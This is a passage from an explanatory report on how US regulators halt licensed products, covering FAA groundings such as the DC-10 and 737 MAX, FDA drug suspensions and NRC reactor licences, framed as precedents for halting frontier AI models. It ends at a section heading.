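# Aircraft groundings, clinical holds and reactor shutdown orders as precedents for halting AI

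## What it takes to halt a licensed product

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop using, testing, selling or operating something. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue halt orders for aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines and several other products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for nuclear reactors. An order can cover a single machine or, in some cases, every product of one design. In an emergency, the agencies can issue an order before the owner has had a hearing.

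Halting a product became a practical question for AI in June 2026, when a US export-control order took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days, although no agency had ever licensed them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) had already used the FAA, FDA and NRC as patterns for a scheme to approve frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They found that no agency yet had the authority to run such a scheme.

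### Three agencies and the rule they share

The FAA approves aircraft in layers. A type certificate approves a design, and a production certificate allows a manufacturer to build copies of it. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), a manufacturer goes through seven phases to get both, from early briefings through flight tests to an examination of the factory's quality controls. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* section on aviation bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without one in effect. A manufacturer with a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. Each aircraft's permission to fly therefore depends on the approval of the design, so a serious doubt about the design applies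 to every copy.

The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services and has more than 18,000 employees. Under the U.S. Code (2020), nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an FDA approval is in effect for it. The company does the laboratory, animal and human testing. FDA staff review the results and judge whether the benefits to users outweigh the risks, so approval does not mean that a drug is harmless. Much of what the agency regulates falls outside this rule. Cosmetics and dietary supplements, for example, generally go on sale without prior approval, so the FDA has no approval to withdraw and must use other means to act against them.

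Congress created the NRC as an independent agency in 1974. The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015) makes it unlawful to possess or use a reactor without an NRC licence. The NRC oversees 94 commercial power reactors, whose licences run for 40 years and can be renewed for 20 more at a time. The NRC counts about 80 different designs among them, so two American reactors are seldom as alike as two airliners of the same type.

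In all three fields, operation is unlawful until the agency permits it, and a halt withdraws that permission. The agency only has to show that it has grounds for withdrawing permission, which is usually much easier than showing that the owner committed a crime or caused an injury.

Approval also changes who suffers from a lack of evidence. Before approval, the applicant has to wait while data are missing, but afterwards the product may stay in use until the agency finds a reason to stop it. Such reasons do turn up. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, cite a count of 548 new chemical entities that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999: 45 received the agency's most prominent safety warning after approval, and 16 left the market.

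### The six parts of a halt power

In a hypothetical country, a Ropeway Office licenses cable cars. One morning a cabin slips on its cable, and an inspector finds a crack in its clamp. The law lets the office's director suspend a licence at once if there are reasonable grounds to believe that passengers are in immediate danger. The director signs a suspension order that afternoon. The operator must stop the lift on receiving the order and gets a hearing within five days. The lift reopens once a new clamp has passed a load test with an inspector watching.

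The episode contains the six parts that any halt power needs in some form.

| Part | What it is | In the cable-car case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal hook | The licence, approval or registration that the regulator can suspend | The lift's operating licence |
| Trigger | The state of affairs that permits a halt | Immediate danger to passengers |
| Evidence standard | How sure the regulator has to be that this state of affairs exists | Reasonable grounds |
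| Instrument | The legal act that stops the activity, and the moment it binds | A suspension order, binding on receipt |
| Review after the fact | The owner's chance to contest the halt | A hearing within five days |
| Conditions for release | What the owner has to show before resuming | A new clamp and a witnessed load test |

Triggers and evidence standards are easy to confuse because statutes often put both into one phrase. For example, the federal surface coal mining law considered in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981) requires the Secretary of the Interior to stop a mining operation immediately if an inspection reveals a violation that puts the public in imminent danger. The danger is imminent if a condition could "reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm" to people outside the mine before it can be fixed. The trigger is substantial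 physical harm that would occur before a repair, and the evidence standard is a reasonable expectation of that harm, which is well short of proof. A legislature could narrow this power by requiring stronger evidence of the same harm, or widen it by applying the same standard to slower harms.

The mining law also provides a step short of a stop order. For a less serious violation, the Secretary issues a notice with a deadline and orders a stop only if the operator misses it. An operator under a stop order can ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary must answer within five days. The operator can then seek a formal hearing and go to court. The order lapses after 30 days unless the government holds a public hearing at or near the mine, so officials cannot keep an emergency measure in place by doing nothing.

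A halt also depends on who may order it. *P.L. 75–717* (U.S. Congress, 1938), the basic food and drug statute, as later amended, lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an imminent hazard to public health, with an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary may not delegate that decision, so although the power is about as fast on paper as a halt power can be, using it requires the personal attention of a cabinet member.

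### One unit, one company, a whole class

The director of the Ropeway Office closed one lift. If the inspector then discovers that its operator has been inventing maintenance records, the director might close all of that operator's lifts, including those with sound clamps. Or if the crack began with a flaw in the casting, and forty lifts around the country use the same clamp, the director might close all forty, whoever owns them.

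Halting a unit, a company or a class requires different evidence. To halt one unit, a regulator needs to know its physical condition. To halt a company, the regulator needs evidence about whether the company's records, staff and promises deserve trust. To halt a class, the regulator has to believe that the fault lies in something all the members share, often after only one or two failures. That inference is hard because a cracked clamp, for example, may be the result of a bad casting or a bad design, and at first nobody knows which.

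How easily a regulator can halt a whole class of products depends partly on what each license covers. Every aircraft of a type depends on one type certificate, so the FAA already has a defined class to ground, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A drug approval covers every dose the company sells under it, so suspending the approval stops the whole product. The NRC licenses individual plants, and with some 80 designs among 94 reactors, a fault at one plant may not affect many others. A class halt of reactors would more likely concern a shared component or operating practice than a shared design.

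Courts have long been wary of halts that reach wider than the evidence. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry they considered putrid, and the warehouse refused to hand them over. The city then stopped the warehouse's entire business, although it held about two million dollars' worth of other goods, and threatened to arrest anyone who moved anything in or out. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the power to seize the poultry but remarked that stopping the whole business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The remark was not a ruling, because the company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point. The city also had no evidence against the other goods. Halting a whole company would be much easier to defend if the order rested on proof of falsified records.

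### The two errors

A regulator with incomplete evidence may mistakenly halt something safe or let something dangerous run. Political scientists and economists call these mistakes "Type I" and "Type II" errors, terms borrowed from statistics, but they disagree on which is which, so it is safer to describe the mistakes in plain words. Carpenter and Ting call approving a bad drug a Type I error in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), while Viscusi and Zeckhauser call it Type II.

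Carpenter and Ting give examples of a dangerous drug that stayed on sale and a useful one that was delayed. The painkiller Vioxx was sold until September 2004, when its maker, Merck, voluntarily withdrew it after a trial found twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. By their account, an FDA epidemiologist suggested in a memorandum that the drug had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths in five years. Beta-blockers, which are heart drugs, reached American patients late, and one critic of the FDA estimated that the delay caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting point out that this estimate had no rigorous statistical method behind it and that they knew of no replication. Some imbalance in the evidence is probably unavoidable, because investigators can count the patients harmed by a dangerous product, while the people a missing product would have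 saved are mixed in with everyone else who died of the same disease.

How sure a regulator should be before halting a product depends on the harm from leaving a dangerous product running (*H*) and the cost of halting a safe one (*C*). If *p* is the probability that the product is dangerous, halting is the better choice when *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*). Suppose closing the forty lifts for a week would waste 2 million if the clamps are sound, and leaving them open would do 38 million worth of harm if they are not. The director should then close them as soon as the chance of a bad clamp passes 5 percent. Real regulators seldom have such figures, and many people object to putting deaths and lost revenue on one scale. The arithmetic still explains why emergency statutes require reasonable grounds rather than proof. When the harm is far larger than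 the cost of halting, a regulator should act well before danger is more likely than not.

However, officials may not weigh the two errors evenly. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the FDA gives too much weight to deaths from drugs it has approved, relative to deaths from the lack of drugs it hasn't approved, and that fear of blame makes this worse. They express the bias as a multiplier, *w*, on a drug's harm. With *w* at 1.5, a patient would only just accept a drug with a 15 percent chance of saving their life and a 10 percent chance of ending it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would set *w* at 1 to maximise the chance of survival.

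Their argument about approvals does not carry over neatly to halts. An official acts by approving a new drug but by stopping a product already in use, so one who dreads causing harm through his or her own actions will be slow to do either. In the cable-car example, multiplying the loss from a mistaken closure by 1.5 raises the threshold for closing from 5 to about 7 percent. Blame may push the other way, since after a second accident everyone will ask who allowed the product to stay in use.

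Viscusi and Zeckhauser hold that, of two drugs with the same expected risk, a regulator should prefer the one whose risk is less certain, because use will reveal more about it. This makes sense only if someone can act when a drug proves riskier than expected. A dependable power to halt products therefore protects against uncertain ones and is also a reason to approve them sooner.

### Why emergency law puts the hearing second

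American law ordinarily favours the licence holder. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency that wants to suspend or revoke a licence must first give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. The rule has exceptions for wilful misconduct and for cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The NRC repeats the rule and its exceptions in its regulation on licences for nuclear materials.

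Beyond the statute, the Constitution forbids government to take property without due process of law, and a licence that someone already holds can count as property. Courts weigh the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of that procedure. Mark and Scher cite two cases about driving licences with different results. In one, the Supreme Court required Georgia to hold a hearing before suspending the licences of uninsured drivers who had been in an accident and had not put up money to cover possible claims. In the other, it let states suspend, without a prior hearing, the licences of motorists who refused an alcohol test. Drunk drivers are an immediate danger to others on the road, whereas Georgia's rule protected people from unpaid judgments.

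In the poultry case, the warehouse plausibly objected that the barrels were in cold storage and could easily have stayed there until a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court left the legislature to decide whether a hearing had to come first, but insisted that the inspectors' opinion bound nobody. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officers who had destroyed the food would then have to convince a jury that it was unfit to eat.

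In *Hodel*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a modern regulatory agency. Congress had written the power to stop mines with the Buffalo Creek flood in mind, when a coal waste dam collapsed in West Virginia in 1972, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. A lower court struck the power down as too subjective. Inspectors had issued three stop orders against one company that were overturned on appeal, and the company had lost a good deal of money. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision. It held that protecting public health and safety justified acting first, that the criteria were specific enough to restrain inspectors, and that the successful appeals were evidence that the review procedure worked. It also refused to cut the time allowed for a reply from five days to 24 hours, as the lower court had wanted. The justices said a pattern of arbitrary orders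 might make a different case, but three mistakes fell far short of that.

The halt can come before the hearing because waiting for a hearing would leave people exposed to any real danger, while a prompt hearing after a mistaken halt can at least limit the loss. But the Court has tied this reasoning to cases "where only property rights are concerned", and some halts affect more than property. Suspending a drug can deprive patients of treatment they depend on, and a later hearing cannot make up for the weeks they went without it.

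## The FAA's legal tools for grounding aircraft

Grounding an airliner mostly costs airlines and manufacturers money, so it fits the rule that an agency may act first and hold the hearing later. The FAA can ground an aircraft type by issuing an airworthiness directive (a rule requiring operators to deal with an unsafe condition in the type), issuing an emergency order that forbids flights, or suspending the design's type certificate. In an emergency, any of these can stop a fleet within a day, but they require different findings and have different appeal routes. Certificate holders can take some appeals to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that also investigates accidents.

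| | Airworthiness directive | Emergency order | Certificate suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | An official with delegated authority | The Administrator, who heads the FAA | The Administrator or a senior FAA lawyer |
| Required finding | An unsafe condition that other aircraft of the type probably share | An emergency requiring immediate action | Safety and the public interest require it |
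| When it binds | On a set date, or on receipt in an emergency | At once | After a chance to reply, or at once in an emergency |
| Whom it reaches | Operators of the affected aircraft | Whoever the order covers | The certificate holder and, through the certificate, US-registered aircraft of the type |
| Where appeals go | A federal court of appeals | A federal court of appeals | The NTSB, then a court |

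### Airworthiness directives

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues a directive when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that others of the same design probably have it or will develop it. The second finding allows the FAA to act on other products of that design, not just the one where the defect was found. A directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on how crews use the aircraft, and an operator who ignores it commits a new violation with every flight.

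Many airworthiness directives let aircraft keep flying while the work is being done. A directive effectively grounds aircraft when operators must finish the work before the next flight and either the work is slow or nobody yet knows what repair is needed. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 by emergency directive in 2013.

The NTSB's (1979) report on the crash of a DC-10 airliner at Chicago in May 1979 reproduces several directives that applied "before further flight". The director of the FAA's Western Region signed them under delegated authority, so a directive can be issued without involving the agency's head. One required operators to inspect the pylons, which attach the engines to the wings, and to repeat some checks every 100 flight hours. Another required operators to report the results of their wing slat inspections within 24 hours. The FAA can therefore use directives to gather evidence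 as well as to act on it. Inspections under earlier directives had revealed the cracks that led the FAA to ground every American DC-10.

The FAA usually publishes a draft airworthiness directive and invites comments. According to the FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the agency can skip this step when operators must finish the required work in less than 60 days. It then adopts the directive immediately, takes comments afterwards and may change the directive in response.

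An emergency directive is even faster. The FAA sends it by fax, letter or other means to all known owners and operators of the affected US-registered aircraft. It binds only those who receive it, according to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, so the FAA also publishes the text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, normally within 30 days. This method works because aircraft are registered, so the FAA knows whom to contact.

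Operators can propose another way of dealing with the unsafe condition and use it once the responsible FAA manager approves. They can also usually fly an aircraft to a repair base, unless the FAA decides that the flight would be unsafe.

### Emergency orders

The U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* section gives the Administrator a much broader power. When the Administrator "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety and requires immediate action, he or she can issue orders or regulations at once, with or without notice and without the usual procedures of the Administrative Procedure Act. The evidence standard is the Administrator's opinion, and the law does not require him or her to identify a defect, so this is the easiest of the three powers to use when nobody knows why an aircraft crashed.

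The Administrator must also begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately and give it priority where practicable. The 1958 version of the law described emergency orders as "just and reasonable" and limited them to what was essential for air safety. Congress removed both the description and the limit as surplus when it reorganised the aviation statutes in 1994.

The U.S. Code's *Judicial review* section gives anyone with a substantial interest in an FAA order 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. The court can put the order on hold for good cause, but it must accept the FAA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. An airline would therefore struggle to win an argument about engineering, and would have a better chance if it could show that the FAA exceeded its legal powers.

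### Suspending a type certificate

The U.S. Code also lets the FAA suspend a certificate if it decides, after a reinspection or other investigation, that safety and the public interest require it. The FAA must tell the holder its reasons beforehand, even in an emergency. Outside emergencies, the holder can also contest them, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board* allows 15 days to respond. The same regulation delegates the power to suspend to the FAA's Chief Counsel, the deputies and the Assistant Chief Counsel for Enforcement. Under this regulation, a staff lawyer could therefore ground an airliner type, although the Administrator made the decision personally in 1979.

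An appeal to the NTSB normally puts the suspension on hold. If the FAA declares an emergency, the suspension stays in force, but anyone affected has 48 hours to ask the board to review whether the emergency is real. The board must rule on that request within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. Unlike a court, the board can reject the FAA's findings of fact and make its own.

Congress added the quick review of emergency orders in 2000, after an FAA case against the airshow pilot Bob Hoover. None of the 24 people who applied in the first six months got an order put on hold, according to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*. All 24 were airmen appealing the loss of their own certificates, but the board might review an order that grounded hundreds of airliners more closely.

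### Why the FAA suspended the DC-10's certificate

The FAA had first tried a directive, which it issued three days after the Chicago crash and tightened twice within a week, but reports of cracked pylon mountings kept arriving. A preliminary audit also suggested that the pylon design might not comply with the rules under which the FAA had certified the aircraft. This put the approval itself in doubt, so suspending it was a natural response.

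Administrator Langhorne Bond suspended the DC-10's type certificate on 6 June 1979. His order, which the NTSB quoted in its report, invoked both the suspension power and the emergency power as they stood in the 1958 law. Bond had "reason to believe" that the design might not meet the requirements for a type certificate, but he did not claim to have proved it defective. The suspension was to last until the FAA could find that the design met the requirements. The order grounded 138 aircraft at eight US airlines for 37 days, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing*. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, called it "an extreme and unwarranted act".

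The FAA grounded the 787 with an emergency directive and the 737 MAX with an emergency order, leaving both type certificates in place. We can only infer why, but the DC-10 case suggests some reasons.

When the FAA grounds an aircraft by suspending its certificate, it risks losing an appeal. On 12 July 1979, *Blow to DC10 hopes* (Bloxham, 1979) reported that Judge William Fowler had sided with an airline and would lift the DC-10's grounding in 48 hours unless the FAA appealed to the full National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). (The article placed Fowler on the U.S. Supreme Court, but he was an administrative law judge at the NTSB.) The FAA's lawyer promised an appeal and said a separate order against taking off or landing in the United States would keep the DC-10s grounded in any case. The FAA ended the suspension itself on 13 July. A single judge had come close to overruling it on whether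 an airliner was safe to fly, and only the separate order would have kept the DC-10s grounded. A challenge to an emergency order bypasses the NTSB and goes to a court that largely has to accept the FAA's findings of fact.

Suspension also makes it harder to resume flights. Bond had committed the FAA to finding that the DC-10 met the applicable certification criteria before it could fly again, whereas an emergency order can end when the emergency does. The evidence in 2019 probably mattered too, because the FAA suspected that two crashes had a common cause but had not found that the MAX fell short of its certification rules.

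### Foreign aircraft and *British Caledonian v. Bond*

Suspending the DC-10's type certificate grounded only US-registered aircraft. Later the same day, Bond used the emergency power to issue Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40, which barred DC-10s of any nationality from US airspace. This regulation was probably the separate order the FAA's lawyer mentioned in July.

Several foreign governments grounded their own DC-10s after the American suspension. European regulators then agreed on a special inspection and maintenance programme, and on 19 June Britain let its aircraft fly again under it. Other European countries did the same. At a meeting in Paris on 25 June they asked the United States to readmit the aircraft, but it refused and kept the ban until 13 July. British Caledonian, Lufthansa, Swissair and Balair took the FAA to court.

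The airlines won in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (Robb, 1981). The federal appeals court in Washington relied on Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Each member must recognise an airworthiness certificate from the country where an aircraft is registered, provided that country's requirements meet the treaty's minimum standards. American law required Bond, the FAA Administrator, to act consistently with treaties. He could therefore reject a British certificate only by finding that Britain had failed to observe the minimum standards, and he had made no such finding. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that the FAA did not question whether foreign governments had met the standards.

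The government had several other arguments:

- **The ban was already over.** Robb replied that emergency orders of this kind are usually too short for a court to review while they last, and the FAA still claimed the power to issue another.
- **The treaty lets a country close its airspace in an emergency.** Robb read that article as a power to keep all aircraft out when conditions on the ground make flying dangerous or intrusive. It did not let a country exclude one model because it doubted the design.
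- **Agreements with individual countries allow immediate action against their airlines.** They do, if the other government is not maintaining safety standards or its airline is breaking American rules, but the FAA had not alleged either. Robb accepted that such a charge was diplomatically sensitive and wrote that the government "must grasp that nettle" if it wanted to rely on one.
- **The foreign certificates rested on the American type certificate and fell with it.** Robb did not decide whether this could ever be a good argument. The record did not show that these certificates rested on the American one, and Britain had required additional evidence of its own.

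The ruling limits the FAA's power over foreign aircraft, but it came too late to return any DC-10 to service. To fly during a five-week ban, an airline would need a court to suspend the order, and Robb noted that courts refuse emergency relief more often than not.

### The 737 MAX order, clause by clause

Acting Administrator Daniel Elwell signed the order grounding the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash. The full text is in the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Elwell cited the emergency power and the FAA's general power to issue orders, and left the type certificate in place.

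The order barred operators with US certificates from flying the MAX anywhere in the world, and barred anyone, American or foreign, from flying one in US territory.

The order took effect immediately, but any aircraft already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing", so crews did not have to divert to unfamiliar airports. Because the aircraft could not take off again, the halt was complete within one flight.

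While the fleet was grounded, the FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs, maintenance or production testing. It could also issue experimental certificates for testing design changes, so Boeing could work on a remedy.

The order had no end date, but the FAA Administrator was to rescind or modify it once the bans were no longer necessary to address the emergency. Unlike a stop order under the surface mining law, it would stay in effect even if the government held no hearing.

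Elwell found that an emergency existed but did not find that the MAX was unsafe. New information from the wreckage and refined satellite data showed similarities between the crashes that justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". The statute requires the FAA to begin a proceeding immediately, but the order said only that the FAA "intends to initiate a proceeding, as appropriate".

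The FAA could fine a small business up to $13,333, or a pilot up to $1,466, for each prohibited flight. It could also take away an airline's operating certificate, a much more serious threat to a large carrier than a fine. Anyone challenging a grounding order had 60 days to go to a court of appeals.

The ban on foreign operators is hard to reconcile with the *British Caledonian* ruling. Elwell did not find that any foreign government had failed to meet the treaty's minimum standards. He also left the type certificate in place, so the FAA could not have argued that foreign certificates had lost their validity along with it. But European airlines had little reason to sue, since their own regulator had grounded the MAX a day earlier.

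### The European directive

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) stopped MAX flights from 19:00 UTC on 12 March. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2019) gave the reason that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events". EASA named no defect and described the directive as an interim measure until more information was available.

The FAA acted on evidence that the crashes might be connected, while EASA acted because nobody had ruled a connection out. EASA's test is much easier to meet after two crashes of a new model, so a regulator can act sooner. Regulators using it would also ground more aircraft that later prove safe, because investigators can seldom rule out a common cause within days.

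EASA could ground the MAX without waiting for the FAA, even though it was an American design, because EASA had certified the aircraft itself and could issue its own directives. Its directive was also stricter in some ways. It allowed each aircraft one non-commercial trip, of up to three flights, to a place where engineers could work on it. It made no exception for aircraft already in the air so, read literally, it put any still flying at 19:00 in breach until they landed.

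## What evidence has grounded a whole aircraft type

EASA and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX before either could explain its second crash. Regulators rarely have an explanation when they ground an aircraft type. In most of the following cases, they knew which part had failed but not why.

| Aircraft | What happened | Deaths | Days to the order | Aircraft covered | What regulators knew about the cause | Who acted first |
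|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | Engine and pylon tore off at Chicago, 25 May 1979 | 273 | 12 | 138 at US airlines | Several aircraft had cracked pylon mountings | The FAA |
| 787 | Battery failures in Boston and Japan, 7 and 16 January 2013 | 0 | 9 from the first, 0 from the second | 50 worldwide, 6 of them American | Batteries had overheated, for unknown reasons | Two Japanese airlines |
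| 737 MAX | Crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | 346 | 135 from the first, 3 from the second | 387 worldwide, 74 of them American | The flight paths were similar, and one system was a suspect in both crashes | China |
| 737-9 | Door plug blew out over Oregon, 5 January 2024 | 0 | 1 | 171 at US airlines or in US territory | The plug had come off, for unknown reasons | Alaska Airlines |
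| MD-11 | Engine and pylon tore off at Louisville, 4 November 2025 | 15 | 4 | More than 50 in service | The pylon had come off, for unknown reasons | UPS and FedEx |
| A320 family | Sudden drop in flight, 30 October 2025 | 0 | 29 | About 6,000 worldwide | Solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data | Airbus |

### Grounding aircraft without knowing the cause

Twelve days after an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, the FAA grounded the type, when nobody could yet tell whether the cause was a maintenance problem or a design flaw. The plane had lost its left engine and the pylon that held it during take-off. The loss cut hydraulic lines, slats on the left wing retracted, and the wing stalled. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. The NTSB later traced the damage to maintenance. To save time, the airline's mechanics had been removing the engine and pylon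 in one piece with a forklift, which could damage the mounting. Many of the grounded DC-10s had probably never gone through that procedure.

The FAA moved faster when almost the same thing happened to an MD-11, a later aircraft derived from the DC-10. A UPS cargo flight lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed the three crew and 12 people on the ground. UPS and FedEx stopped flying the type three days later on Boeing's recommendation. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, without knowing why the pylon had come off. Within another week it extended the directive to the few remaining DC-10s because their pylons were similar. In January 2026 the NTSB disclosed that Boeing had told operators in 2011, 14 years before the crash, about earlier failures of a bearing in the same mounting, but had not considered them a danger to flight.

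No one died in the 787 incidents. A battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines aircraft in Boston, and nine days later an All Nippon Airways crew made an emergency landing in Japan after another battery failed. Both airlines parked their 787s, and the FAA grounded the US fleet the same day. The NTSB finished its investigation of the Boston fire in November 2014. The investigation found inadequate testing and flawed technical assumptions, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX. If the FAA had waited for those findings before grounding the 787, the aircraft would have flown for another 22 months with batteries that could catch fire.

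In 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. Alaska Airlines stopped flying its own 737-9s that night, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). A month later, investigators reported that four bolts that should have held the plug were missing, according to CNN's *NTSB report says key bolts missing from door plug in Boeing blowout*. They inferred this partly from the lack of damage where the bolts belonged. By then the 19-day grounding had ended. Missing bolts are a mistake in building one aircraft and do not show that the design is bad, but the same factory had built other aircraft, and the FAA could not know how many had the same problem until someone inspected them.

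The A320 case went differently because a quick remedy was available. A JetBlue A320 dropped suddenly on its way from Mexico to New Jersey, and at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer, and alerted airlines on 28 November. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, requiring a fix before the affected aircraft returned to normal flights. Most aircraft only needed an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours to install, and nearly all were flying again within days.

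One incident without deaths could justify a few hours' work on each of 6,000 airliners, but it would hardly have justified keeping them on the ground for weeks. However, Airbus had to diagnose the fault before anyone knew that older software would fix it, and the aircraft kept flying with the fault for 29 days.

### The forecast after the Lion Air crash

The 737 MAX is the hardest of these cases to explain, because after the first crash the FAA knew which system had failed and still let the type keep flying.

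Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the one it used on this flight was wrong by 21 degrees, so the software kept forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

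The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, as FlightGlobal recounts. It reminded pilots what to do if the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, moved without their command. The House Transportation Committee learned that FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft and then deleted the reference. Most MAX pilots first heard of the system from the press or from a message that Boeing sent to airlines three days after the directive.

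Boeing was also reassessing the danger. On 15 November, its safety review board classed the fault as a safety issue because a crew's wrong response to a bad sensor could lead to the loss of an aircraft more than once in a billion flights (House Transportation Committee hearing record, 2020).

FAA staff then estimated the risk using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). In outline, TARAM multiplies how often a fault will occur by the chance that it ends in a crash, then scales the result to how much the fleet will fly. The staff assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). They still forecast 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing left MCAS as it was. They expected more than 2,900 deaths, including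 some on the ground.

Accounts differ on how long that life was. The House committee used 30 years, which gives 0.51 crashes a year, or about one every two years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports about 45 years, which gives 0.34 a year, or about one every three years. Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) gives the rate as "every two or three years", which covers both. Both lifespans could be right if each aircraft flies for 30 years and Boeing builds them over 15 years.

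These averages describe 4,800 aircraft, most of them not yet built. Over 30 years, 4,800 aircraft accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so the forecast amounts to one fatal crash in roughly 9,400 aircraft-years. At that rate, the 387 aircraft in the world fleet in March 2019 would have a fatal crash about once every 24 years. The fleet was smaller in October 2018, and the chance of a crash between then and 10 March 2019 was only about 1 percent. The FAA expected Boeing to have a remedy by July 2019, and the chance of a crash between October and July was about 3 percent.

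These figures help explain the decision to keep flying. FAA staff forecast fifteen crashes if the aircraft was never fixed, but nobody proposed leaving it unfixed. On the form they prepared for their review board, staff described the risk to the fleet as low enough for flights to continue until airlines had installed the changes. FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson, who took office after the grounding, later told the committee in writing that TARAM was not the agency's only basis for decisions. He wrote that, before staff finished the forecast, the FAA had already issued the directive and determined that Boeing must change the design.

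Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft once it had the forecast. Marco Eagle reports that he said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the total over a fleet's life depends on how many aircraft the manufacturer sells. But an aircraft type with a 3 percent chance of a fatal crash in eight or nine months, from one known fault, is very dangerous by the standards of modern airliners. At about 190 deaths per crash, the forecast implied five or six expected deaths before the remedy arrived.

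### What the forecast left out

The forecast depended heavily on how often pilots would respond correctly. If one crew in ten failed to do so, instead of one in a hundred, the forecast would rise to about 154 crashes, and the chance of a second crash by 10 March would rise from about 1 percent to 11 percent.

The FAA had little basis for choosing between these figures. According to HSToday's summary of a 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency lacked numerical data on how pilots react to abnormal situations and had not updated its risk assessment guidance for more than a decade. Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* describes a separate review by the National Academy of Sciences, which found that staff needed more training and expertise in TARAM.

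The limited evidence on pilots' reactions was discouraging. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. Boeing told the House Transportation Committee that it could find no record of sharing the test result with the FAA.

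The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. So two crews had faced the fault before the FAA made its forecast, and one had lost the aircraft. Two cases are a tiny sample, but if only one crew in a hundred fails, the chance of any failure in two attempts is about 2 percent. The FAA could reply that neither crew had received the directive, and that later crews would do better. That was a reasonable hope, but nobody had tested it under realistic conditions.

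A real failure also looks quite different from a checklist item. Captain Cox, a pilot, testified in December 2019 that around seven failures appear at once as the aircraft leaves the ground. One of them makes the control column shake loudly in the pilot's hands. He agreed with DeFazio that "pandemonium" was the right word. TARAM uses a single probability of a correct response, which doesn't show these conditions. It also doesn't indicate when that probability is mostly a guess.

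The forecast also did not reach everyone who needed it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told committee staff that he was not familiar with its details. On 14 February 2019 he and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". Six days earlier, FAA staff had drafted a review of MCAS that found no violation of the rules. That finding was little reassurance, because a compliant aircraft can still be dangerous if the rules are based on the same optimistic view of pilots.

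Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft in the five months between the crashes. The fleet grew by more than half while the FAA accepted the risk to it.

### Three days in March 2019

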